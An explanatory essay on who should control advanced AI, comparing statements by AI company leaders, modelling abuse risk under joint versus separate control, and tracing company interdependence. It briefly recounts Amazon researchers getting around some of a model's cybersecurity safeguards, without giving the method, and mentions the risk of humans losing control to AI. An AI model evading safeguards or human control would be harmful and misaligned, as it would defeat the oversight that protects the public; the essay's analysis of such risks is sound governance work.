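# Who should control advanced AI if no single company should: companies together, states or the public

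## What does it mean to control advanced AI, and who could hold that control?

Advanced AI means the most capable AI systems that companies now build and their expected successors, which may include superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Only a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, train models at or near the highest current capability. They are called frontier companies. A frontier company buys or rents a very large amount of computing power and uses it to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds to what a user types. It then tests the model, decides what it should refuse to do, and sells access. The business has grown fast. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to Mint's *The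 biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*.

Many people expect advanced AI to bring unusual power to whoever directs it. Some of that power would be economic. Mint reports that the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public points to an opportunity of about $40 trillion, the company's estimate of the value of the world's knowledge work in 2025. The figure measures the work AI might do, not what anyone will earn from it, and it comes from a firm that was looking for investors, but even a tenth of it would be $4 trillion a year. The power could also be military. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has written that coming models could greatly speed up research on weapons, as well as in biology and economics. Political power could follow from both, since a ruler or employer who can replace clerks,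 analysts and soldiers with software needs the consent of fewer people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, lists the concentration of power among the risks that can arise even if no AI system misbehaves. These are all forecasts, and some of the forecasters have a stake in them, but the possibility is serious enough that people argue about who should be in charge.

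### Control as a set of decision rights

"Control" sounds like one thing that somebody either has or lacks. It is easier to reason about as a bundle of decision rights, where a decision right is the power to settle one matter about an AI system. Somebody controls advanced AI to the extent that they hold these rights in practice, whether or not the law grants them. Six of them cover most of what people argue about:

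- whether to train a more capable model, and how fast;
- who holds the trained parameters, and who else may have a copy;
- which values and limits the developers build into the model;
- who may use the model, and for what;
- who gets the gains;
- who can stop training, withdraw a model or cut off a user.

Different parties can hold different rights over a model. Being able to switch it off doesn't give someone the ability to make it do anything, and a person who profits from it may have no say over its behaviour.

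Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, shows how different parties can hold different rights over the same model. Anthropic trained the model and chose its limits. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that on 12 June the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model that few customers could use. The order was an export control. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) explains that any foreign person would need a licence from a bureau of the Commerce Department.

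CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). The definition of control covers practice as well as law because an order that legally restricted only some people's use can, as here, stop a model worldwide.

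The trigger came from another party, Amazon. Its researchers had found a way around some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and, according to press accounts summarised by Fortune (2026), the company took the finding to the White House. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, and its cloud service also sells access to Fable 5. Amazon had no formal right to stop the model, but it seems to have had a good deal of influence over whether somebody else would.

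Fable 5 began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Before then, Anthropic had worked with the Commerce Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, on an extra filter that detects prompts of the reported kind and sends them to an older model. Anthropic claims the filter works in more than 99% of test cases, according to The Tech Portal. So a public agency helped set the model's limits too, although Anthropic left the underlying model unchanged. Mythos 5 came back only for a limited number of vetted American organisations.

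Suppliers of chips and cloud computing have the right to cut off an AI company, though they have rarely needed to use it. A frontier model cannot run without their machines, and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), building on earlier work about computing power, describes cloud providers as possible record keepers, verifiers and enforcers of rules. AI companies depend heavily on these suppliers. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing, and Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, which adds up the contracts with named suppliers, arrives at roughly $637 billion. But suppliers that own shares in an AI company would hurt their own investment by cutting it off. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the chip company Broadcom, which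 supplies Anthropic with equipment and offers it financing, also bought about $1 billion of its shares in November 2026, and that Google bought about $10 billion.

Customers have less control. They choose what to use the model for, within terms that the company writes, and they can leave. Five customers brought in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, so the company presumably listens to those five in a way that it does not listen to an ordinary user. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that when users lack a real alternative, the provider makes the decisions, because it can change its terms and restrict access. The paper argues that explaining the system to users does not solve this, because it leaves open whether people wanted to adopt the system at all and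 which decisions they would rather not automate.

Even within a single developer, different parties can hold the shareholder votes, the power to choose the board and the claim on profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes such a division. The seven founders jointly own an entity whose single share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes a majority of the board. Strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. Neither the founders' special share nor the trust's carries any claim on profits, though the founders also own ordinary shares that do. Public investors therefore get a share of the gains but very little control. The strength of the trust's power is open to dispute. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close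 reading of the filing, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

### The possible holders

The candidates are one person, one company, a few companies, one state, a group of states, the public, and nobody.

A company may be controlled by one person or by several. A founder who personally controls most of the votes can make the company's decisions alone, whereas seven founders have to agree. Control by a few companies is roughly the present situation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new institutions, counts only four or five giant technology firms, plus the firms that share their computing power, as able to work at the frontier in 2024. It also proposes that the United States and its allies build AI through one public-private partnership, and concedes that this could reduce the number of projects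 from about four to one. The number of projects does not show how many parties hold control, because a group of states might share a single project and one state might host several.

The public could control advanced AI by voting on decisions about it or by having direct access to it, for instance through open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

"Nobody" controlling advanced AI can mean several things. It can mean that nobody builds it. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants this for superintelligence, though a ban would still leave governments with at least one decision right, because they would have to enforce it. It can also mean that development continues without anyone directing it. Rhodes (2026), in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, describes company leaders who say that only government can slow them down and a government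 that leaves the pace to the market, with both pointing to the race with China. Or it can mean that AI systems hold control instead of humans. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, follows the dispute over this prospect among people at the leading companies, several of whom reject it.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats certain AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. This claim is about the systems' effects on society, not personhood, and it does not make an AI system a legitimate candidate to hold control. It does mean that a human holder's rights may shrink in practice even if they are formally unchanged.

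### Singular, joint and separate control

Control is singular when one holder can decide without anyone else's consent, as a person who owns a house outright can decide to sell it. The holder could be a state as well as a company. The Korea Times' *AI supremacy* (2026), an opinion article, argues that "no single corporation or state should hold unilateral control" over the systems that shape people's choices.

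Control is joint when several holders must agree, under some rule, before a decision takes effect. For example, a couple who own a house together must both sign to sell it. Each holder has a veto if the rule requires unanimity, but can be outvoted if it requires only a majority.

Control is separate when several holders each decide alone about their own systems, just as a homeowner can sell a house even if the neighbours disapprove. Competing companies have separate control.

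"Collective control" can mean joint or separate control, since a group holds the control in both cases, but the two differ in what one holder can stop. Under joint control, a decision to go ahead needs everyone's agreement, so any holder can block it by refusing, whereas a holder with separate control can stop only its own system. For example, The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic said, after its own tests, that rival models such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and write similar demonstration attacks. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but if it was right, three weeks without Fable 5 removed one source of the capability and left the others running.

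The type of control can also differ from one right to another. During those weeks, foreigners could get access only if both Anthropic and the Commerce Department consented, which is joint control, even if neither had set out to share it. Anthropic alone could still decide whether to train its next model.

### Where a state belongs

States are hard to place in this scheme. A state acts as a single agent toward outsiders when it signs a treaty, issues an order or commands an army. A company that receives an export directive signed by the Commerce Secretary, for example, faces a single decision-maker. But the same state may represent millions of people who choose its leaders, fill its legislature and sue it in its own courts, though some states answer to one man.

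The founders' share at Anthropic is a smaller example of the same structure. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the share, which then acts as a single block of 50.1%. Control of the block can therefore be called joint from the founders' perspective or singular from everyone else's.

It is clearer to count a state as one holder of control and ask separately whom it answers to. Labeling a democracy "the public" and a dictatorship "one person" doesn't work for people outside the country. The June order, for example, applied to foreign nationals, who have no vote in the United States.

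### Number of holders and accountability

A holder is accountable to the extent that the people affected by its decisions can learn the reasons for them, challenge them before someone independent, and replace the holder or escape its control. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) uses a similar test, judging concentrated power most problematic where people cannot understand a decision, negotiate conditions, change providers or obtain review. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue that delegating tasks to AI systems does not by itself disempower humans, as long as they can still replace the system and revise the arrangement.

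Nothing in such a test mentions how many holders there are, and the two properties can come apart.

| | Those affected can challenge decisions and replace the holder | Those affected cannot |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | An elected government under independent courts, as its own citizens experience it | A dictator, or a company founder whom nobody can outvote |
| Several holders | Elected governments that may act only together and with their parliaments' approval | A military junta, or a cartel of companies that leaves customers nowhere else to go |

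The concentration of power that worries most critics is one in which a few people can impose decisions on many others, who can neither refuse those decisions nor remove the people making them. Every entry in the right-hand column fits that description, so dividing control among four unaccountable holders instead of one may do little for everyone else.

The number of holders still matters because it affects how people can hold power to account. People can switch providers only if there is another provider and the two have not agreed to offer the same terms. Courts and elections can work with a single holder of AI, but only if that holder obeys them. Anthropic's other dispute with the US government is a modest example of a court checking those in power. In March 2026 the Defence Secretary labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually given to firms with ties to foreign adversaries.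 The company sued in two courts, and News Anyway reports that an appeals panel refused to suspend the label while another federal judge paused it. A judge was thus able to delay a decision that one department had made alone. It is much harder to say whether a judge could do the same to a government that also held the most capable AI systems, since a sole holder of great power is the one best placed to stop obeying.

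## What do calls to reject one company's control say about groups and states?

The leaders of several AI companies have said that no single company should control advanced AI. This position rules out sole control by any one company, but leaves open control by several companies acting together or by non-companies, such as states or the public.

Suppose that only three companies, A, B and C, can build the most capable systems. Control could belong to any one of them, any pair, or all three, which makes seven possibilities. Rejecting control by any single company excludes three of the seven. With five companies, it would exclude five of 31. Governments, international bodies and the public are further possibilities.

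Very different arrangements would therefore satisfy the sentence. Companies A, B and C could agree that none of them will train a stronger model without the consent of the other two. They would then have joint control, but a customer who disliked their terms would have no other supplier. A government could take over all three companies and run them as one national project. Its president might decide everything personally, and that would still satisfy the sentence, because a government is not a company. A world body could decide by a majority vote of its member states, and a country that lost the vote would have to accept the result. The present situation, in which rival companies decide separately, also satisfies the sentence, so a company's leader can endorse the sentence without proposing any change.

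Someone who rejects one company's control of advanced AI presumably has a reason, and that reason may also apply to groups of companies or to states. A person who fears monopoly because customers need an alternative will accept three rival companies but object to a pact among them. A person who fears that a few executives will decide for everyone will object to both. A person who thinks private firms should not hold such power at all may welcome a national project. All three could make the same call, so their other statements can help show which reason they hold.

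### Statements about one company, person or country

Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company Alphabet, told the BBC in November 2025 that "no one company should own a technology as powerful as AI" (*Don't blindly trust what AI tells you, says Google's Sundar Pichai*). The interviewer had asked about old messages in which Elon Musk told OpenAI's founders he feared that DeepMind, a laboratory Google now owns, could create an AI "dictatorship". Pichai replied that many companies work on AI. He said he would be concerned if only one firm built it and everyone else had to use that firm's product, but he thought the world was very far from that.

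He worries about a single builder and users who cannot go elsewhere. That is a sensible test for monopoly, but it doesn't help with the pact, since A, B and C are still three companies, or with a government that takes charge of all three. It would be unfair to make much of this, because nobody had asked him about either case.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, usually objects to control by a state as well as by a company. On the podcast *Relentless* in August 2026, he said it would be "very, very bad" for a single company or government to control AI, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). He described the current choice as one between AI authoritarianism and liberty. On David Senra's podcast, he said that people should "deeply control the future", and TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control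 the future* interpreted him as also opposing government regulation of AI.

Altman returned to the subject in posts on X on 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development. Altman wrote that AI progress could go very wrong in two ways: humans could lose control of the future to AI, or power could become too concentrated. The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way* gives his example of the second danger, in which "one person or company" uses an extraordinarily powerful AI to press its worldview on everyone else. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) reports that he also warned that one country or laboratory could gain too much power.

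Altman's September posts rule out control by a single person, company or country. But his reason would also apply to a group. If it is dystopian for one company to press its worldview on everybody, it is hard to see why it would be fine for three companies that had agreed on a worldview beforehand.

The posts also suggest ways for companies to work together. Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* explains that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run is safe, before any run of reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman hoped other companies would build on this, and he favoured shared standards for monitoring models. He welcomed a federal framework and liked the idea of independent auditors, but he did not want companies to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption.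 He thought the government's help was needed mainly for coordination between countries. Companies that jointly set standards for their own industry hold at least one decision right collectively. Altman did not say at what point such a group would itself have too much power.

### Statements that reject a small group

Some writers do object to control by small groups. In *Our principles*, a statement OpenAI published on 26 April, Altman (2026) describes two possible futures, one in which a "small handful of companies" use and control superintelligence and one in which people hold power "in a decentralized way". He much prefers the second, and says OpenAI's goal is to put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible.

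This goes further than Pichai did, because it also rules out a pact of three companies, which is clearly a small handful. But the choice between a small handful of companies and decentralised power leaves out states. A national project run by a government is neither. A reader who accepts that there are only two options cannot ask whether government control would be better or worse than either of them.

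The two options can also come true together. A few companies could decide what to train, which limits to build in and when to withdraw a model, while billions of people use the result every day on the companies' terms. Altman writes that OpenAI wants to allow its users as much autonomy as it reasonably can, which leaves the company to judge what is reasonable. He also says OpenAI may at times have to trade some of that empowerment for resilience. He promises to be open about when and why its principles change, but people would then learn of a decision after the company has made it.

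In *Our principles*, Altman also says that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and not from AI laboratories alone. He expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds. He doesn't say which decisions are key, whose democratic processes he means, or who would announce that such a period had begun. If OpenAI makes that announcement, governments take part only when OpenAI invites them.

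OpenAI said more about states in June than in its April text. In *Built for broad benefit*, which the company published on 8 June, Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) reject power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals". This is the widest exclusion in any of OpenAI's own statements covered here, and it would rule out the pact and, on any natural reading, the national project. They also want an international organisation to help coordinate the leading AI projects, partly so that the world could slow frontier development when safety work needs time to catch up.

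Spreading power widely need not conflict with creating a world body that can slow everybody down, because the right to stop a project doesn't include the right to direct it. Whether the body could stop anything depends on who its members would be, how they would vote, and whether it could order companies to slow down or only ask them to, none of which the June text specifies.

The fullest argument on OpenAI's website against control by small groups is Ball's *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), which carries a disclaimer that it represents only his views. Ball starts from the worry that a ruler who can replace people with software needs fewer people's consent. He adds that data centres could supply the revenue that now comes from taxpayers, and that people could lose their influence even if they kept voting.

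Ball proposes a balance in which "no single actor, or small set of actors, can dominate the rest". He says no company "or oligopoly" should control the economy or the basic structure of society. He also doesn't want power spread as thinly as possible, because a world in which any malicious individual can easily harm millions is out of balance too. People can apply this test of outcomes equally to companies and states by asking whether anyone in an arrangement can dominate the others. The test doesn't cover how to make particular decisions, such as whether to sell a model that finds software vulnerabilities. Ball presents the piece as the start of a research programme, so he may address this later.

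Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also objected to small groups in September. He asked for broad representation from the industry, countries and fields including academia, and supported slower development on condition that "a handful of entities" did not control "this". Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* takes "this" to mean the governance of frontier AI, whereas Infobae takes it to mean the mechanism for slowing down. The second reading is much narrower, because under it a broadly representative body might set the pace while companies kept every other decision.

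On either reading, representation determines who takes part in a decision but not who prevails. A council of 100 members might have 40 from companies, 40 from governments and 20 from universities. Under simple majority rule, the companies and universities together can outvote all the governments. If a measure needs three-quarters of the votes, companies and governments can pass it together, but neither can pass it with only the universities. If it needs unanimity, one company can block the other 99 members. Nadella's condition is compatible with all three voting rules.

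### Leaving the limit to society

*People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's most recent statement, supports competition in which many companies can succeed and rejects a race with one company as "the sole winner". Altman wrote it with Greg Brockman, the company's president, and NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) dates it to 30 November 2026.

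That phrase is about success in a market. Several companies can make money while only one of them holds the most dangerous system. Even if several hold such systems, customers may have little say. The passage rejects a monopoly, and OpenAI gives preventing the concentration of power as one reason for favouring competition. But the passage does not object to a small handful of companies, the outcome Altman had warned against in April.

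Altman and Brockman present states as competitors with a growing security and economic stake in developing the most capable systems. They say developers should keep competing "commercially and nationally" while working together on common standards. They give governments no role in writing those standards, but don't rule one out.

The proposal concerns two decisions, which OpenAI treats differently. One is how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI wants limits because even a perfectly aligned system, one that does what people intend, might be impossible for humans to control if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve, and OpenAI says society must decide where to set them.

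Society cannot answer until somebody specifies a procedure. The US Congress could pass a law, but most of the people superintelligence would affect could not vote for its members. Governments could negotiate a treaty, but a few powerful states would probably have the most influence. Or companies could offer smarter and smarter systems and treat strong sales as permission to continue. Someone could call each of these society's answer, yet they might lead to very different limits. Altman did call the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

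In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* had already proposed that people around the world should "democratically decide" the bounds and default behaviour of AI systems, though it admitted that the company did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. That wording is more demanding than the later "society", which doesn't specify who would decide or how. OpenAI's 2018 Charter also warned against uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. It promised that if a safety-minded project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. That would have turned two projects into one, so the founders can't have objected simply to a small number of projects.

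OpenAI is more specific about the other decision, whether a developer may go past a given level of capability. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of thresholds. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the model does. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), this proposal builds on a 22 November essay in which Pachocki asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress.

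OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The model reads the text piece by piece and assigns a probability to each piece that comes next. If it always gives the right piece a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options.

A threshold of this kind also requires deciding how to measure. Suppose two models each give a sentence a probability of 1 in 256. If one model divides the sentence into four pieces, its perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. If the other divides it into eight pieces, its perplexity is the eighth root, which is 2. Their scores differ by a factor of two even though they predicted the sentence equally well. Measurers can correct for this by counting per character instead of per piece, but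 they still have to agree on which texts to use.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch reporting, says Pachocki accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and that perplexity misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI published, which come from its own internal code. InfoCom also notes that OpenAI leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments could play.

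How much this matters depends on why companies race. OpenAI says that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether rivals have comparable standards. If every company would be careful as long as it knew the others were too, shared standards might work without penalties, provided compliance could be checked. But if some company would rather pull ahead while its rivals wait, it will gain from crossing the threshold early, and a standard without a penalty gives it no reason to stop. OpenAI's proposal needs scores that others can verify in the first case, and an enforcer in the second.

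### Statements that give governments a part

The most detailed treatment of states by the head of an AI company is *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He worries that AI will soon be too capable to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and he wants checks on both. His wording covers groups of companies and groups of states as well as single ones. He objects only to full control and is happy for both to hold some of the power.

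Amodei's fear about governments resembles Ball's. An automated army could follow unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse, and an AI system could work out every citizen's private life from data that is already for sale. Amodei therefore wants courts or a legal review panel to be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. He also proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government may use against them. On companies, he recalls that the East India Company took on some of the qualities of a state. He proposes regulation and more separation of powers within AI companies, and gives the example of the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board.

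Under the regulation, a qualified third party would have to test models above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model or have it withdrawn, but only because of those risks and with safeguards against political favouritism. Amodei compares this to the way aviation regulators treat aircraft. Companies would keep the right to train and sell models, evaluators would supply the evidence, and the state would get a limited right to stop a release.

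By 30 November, Anthropic's CEO wanted the state to have more control. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that he asked for the US government to have the authority to temporarily halt development of a model that had become too powerful to contain easily. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists his other proposals, which include outside evaluators with employee-like access and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Common Dreams found these proposals more detailed and their limits more explicit than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. It also quotes the Democratic congressman Greg Casar, who thinks slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

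A US law gives only one state the right to stop a model. In June, Amodei proposed that democracies form a coalition whose members would share chips with each other, deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules, and reject the use of AI for repression. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so several states would control AI separately, with some common conditions for joining. He doesn't specify who would decide that a member had broken the conditions, or whether it could be expelled. In a September television interview, he went a little further and said, according to Infobae, that he would accept some sort of joint governance by democratic governments.

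Amodei also distinguishes between kinds of state, which Altman does not do when he warns about "a country". Amodei wants democracies to lead and says authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. This makes his position more specific but easier to dispute, because somebody has to decide which states count as democracies, and governments outside the coalition will not see its members as neutral judges.

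### The statements compared

The table below is an interpretation of the wording, and the speakers might classify their statements differently. A holder counts as "left possible" if the statement doesn't exclude it, even if the speaker would probably object to it.

| Statement | Holders it rejects | Holders it leaves possible | Rule or body it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pichai, November 2025 | One company | A few companies, one state, several states, the public | None |
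| Altman, April 2026 | A few companies | The public, one state, several states | Democratic processes, without details |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | A few people, companies or governments | Many holders of each kind | An international organisation that could help slow development |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Companies or governments without checks on them | Companies under public law, a coalition of democracies | Mandatory tests, and a government power to block models |
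| Altman on *Relentless*, August 2026 | One company, one government | A few companies, several states, the public | None |
| Ball, August 2026 | One company, an oligopoly, any small set of actors that dominates the rest | Any arrangement in which powers balance | A balance of power, without a body |
| Nadella, September 2026 | A handful of entities | A broad group from industry, countries and academia | Broad representation, without a voting rule |
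| Altman on X, September 2026 | One person, one company, one country | A few companies, several states, the public | A federal framework and independent auditors |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | One company as sole winner | A few companies, one state, several states, the public | Capability thresholds, with "society" to set the final limit |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Developers who answer to nobody outside | Companies under US law | A government power to halt development |

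Some statements rejecting one company's control do not address groups at all, including Pichai's remark and Altman's on *Relentless*. A speaker who has only rejected control by a single holder could later join a pact of three companies without contradicting himself. If he had spoken only of companies, he could also support a national project.

More often, a proposal names a group without giving a rule for how it makes decisions. This is true to some degree of "society", the democratic processes of Altman's April text, the international organisation, Nadella's broad representation and Amodei's coalition. The danger is that whoever acts first can claim to act for the group. For example, a company with hundreds of millions of users could say that people have chosen its limits by continuing to use the product.

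OpenAI's thresholds set a public rule for what a developer ought to demonstrate, but nobody in particular can stop a developer who hasn't demonstrated it. The same text has a different gap on how intelligent AI should ultimately become, where OpenAI names society as the decision-maker but offers no rule. It is therefore better to sort gaps by decision than to give each text a single label.

Amodei's domestic proposals have a rule and an enforcer, so they fit none of these descriptions. It remains uncertain how well anyone could restrain the enforcer. Amodei says the law must include safeguards against favouritism, but he has not yet designed them.

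### Wording, intentions and conduct

Wording is weak evidence of what somebody intends. Interview answers depend on the question, and posts on X leave out what an essay would include. Altman did not mention states when he set out his two options in April, but six weeks later he and Pachocki listed governments among the dangers. He may have changed his mind, but it's at least as likely that he had held the same view all along and was making a different point. A detailed text doesn't prove sincerity either. Amodei published his November proposals less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. The timing could reflect concern for the company's reputation or willingness to risk the share price, and the text is consistent with either.

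News Anyway points out that Altman warns against concentrated power while OpenAI keeps its main models closed to inspection. TechRadar notes that OpenAI has also released two open-weight models, while Anthropic has released none. These choices do not show who the two companies think should hold the other decision rights.

Both companies have recently accepted delays. OpenAI's pause in September was one, and Anthropic has put off the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. A delay that long can significantly weaken a company's competitive position because, according to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These decisions are better evidence of caution than any essay. But each company made them about its own models and could reverse them without the consent of a rival, a government or the public.

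## Is control by several companies different from control by one?

A company that had promised its rivals to delay development could not resume whenever it liked. Such promises would give the companies joint rather than separate control over at least the pace of development. Whether this would make everyone else safer depends on how the companies make decisions and how alike they are. This is easiest to see with invented numbers.

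Suppose one company has AI so powerful that nobody could stop the company from imposing its decisions on the world, and there is a 10% chance that it would abuse this power. Now suppose four companies take its place, each with the same 10% chance of abusing such power.

Suppose each of four companies has a 10% chance of wanting to abuse the power of advanced AI, and each decides independently. If all four must agree before any of them can use the power, the probability of abuse is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. If any company can act alone, abuse happens if even one wants it. The probability that none does is 0.9⁴, about 65.6%, so the probability of abuse is about 34.4%. Compared with the 10% risk from a single company, abuse is a thousand times less likely when all four must agree and more than three times as likely when each can act alone.

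Real companies are not fully independent. Suppose that half the time all four make a single shared decision, perhaps because the same investors are pressing them, and the other half they decide independently. When the decision is shared, the probability of abuse is 10% under either rule. Averaging the two cases gives an overall probability of 5.0% if all must agree and 22.2% if any can act alone.

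| Who can use the power | Companies always independent | Companies move as one half the time | Companies always move as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Four companies, all must agree | 0.01% | 5.0% | 10% |
| Four companies, any can act alone | 34.4% | 22.2% | 10% |

The number of companies matters less than whether they must all agree and whether they are independent. If all must agree but they move as one half the time, the risk is 5.5% with two companies and 5.0% with a hundred. If four companies must agree and move as one only a tenth of the time, the risk falls to 1.0%. If any company can act alone, adding companies raises the risk, which reaches 57% with eight independent ones.

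### The unilateralist's curse

The situation in the bottom row of the table can be dangerous even if everyone means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes the general problem. Several well-meaning agents can each take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous scientific result, and each does so if it judges that the good would outweigh the harm. Because any agent can misjudge this, the most optimistic one may act even when all the others rightly think the step harmful. The larger the group, the more likely it is that at least one agent is too optimistic.

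For example, suppose that releasing a certain model would do one unit of net harm. Each company independently estimates the effect, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is also one unit, and favours release if its estimate is above zero. A single company would release the model about 16% of the time. If any of four companies can release it alone, the probability of release is about 50%. If all four must agree, it is less than 0.1%.

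However, requiring unanimity can also block beneficial models. If the release would instead do one unit of good, four companies that must all agree will block it half the time, because at least one of them is too pessimistic. Requiring three of the four to agree does better overall. The harmful model then gets through 1.4% of the time and the beneficial one 88% of the time. Whoever designs a joint arrangement has to choose between these errors, and the choice should depend on how bad each would be. If the harm is irreversible, it may be worth blocking a good model for a year to avoid it.

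Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that agents in this position hold back more than their own judgement suggests. The agents could talk to each other first, or leave the choice to a vote. If only one frontier company thinks a training run is safe, it should at least ask why its rivals disagree.

### What the calculation leaves out

The example's most important omission is that rivals can resist. It gives every company decisive power, but it is hard to see how four companies could all have it at once. If one used its model to attack banks, the other three could use theirs to defend them. Four independent companies that can each act alone are safer than a single company if rivals defeat more than about 74% of attempts at abuse. People who favour many competing AI systems are in effect assuming that defence will work at least this often. That may be reasonable for cyberattacks, where defenders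 can patch software, but it is less reasonable for an engineered virus, which could spread before anyone could respond.

Joint control has a matching weakness, because if all four companies agree to abuse their power, nobody with a comparable system is left to oppose them.

The calculation also assumes that the requirement to agree always holds. If it fails one time in ten, because a company secretly breaks its promise and the others then do as they like, the risk rises from 0.01% to 3.4%, almost all of it from those failures. Each company's 10% risk isn't fixed either. It may rise if the company cuts corners because it fears its rivals, or fall if the company behaves better because it fears losing customers.

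Some abuses also require more than one company to take part. Unfair terms, for example, trap customers only if all four companies impose them. If the companies decide independently, the probability that all four will do so is again 0.01%. If they can make agreements, they may be able to arrange it in a single meeting.

An agreement among rivals protects the public from harms that any one company could cause alone, such as releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons, but exposes it to harms that the companies could cause only together. People who disagree about whether AI companies should slow down together mostly disagree about which of these dangers is greater, and whether an agreement can reduce one without increasing the other.

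### How independent are the frontier companies?

The frontier companies share owners, suppliers and partners. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, described some of these links in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received large ownership stakes or shares of revenue, along with some rights to be consulted and some exclusive rights. The AI developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that the cloud companies could also gain access to sensitive technical and business information that others lacked.

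The stakes have since become more valuable. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article, reports that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and has rights to its intellectual property until 2032, and that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Google complicates a count of independent companies the most, because it trains its own frontier models and also owns part of Anthropic.

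There is even less variety further up the supply chain. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that TSMC has a near monopoly on making advanced chips, and that ASML is almost the only source of a machine essential to making them. A shortage at either would slow all the frontier companies at once, and a government that could give orders to either could do the same.

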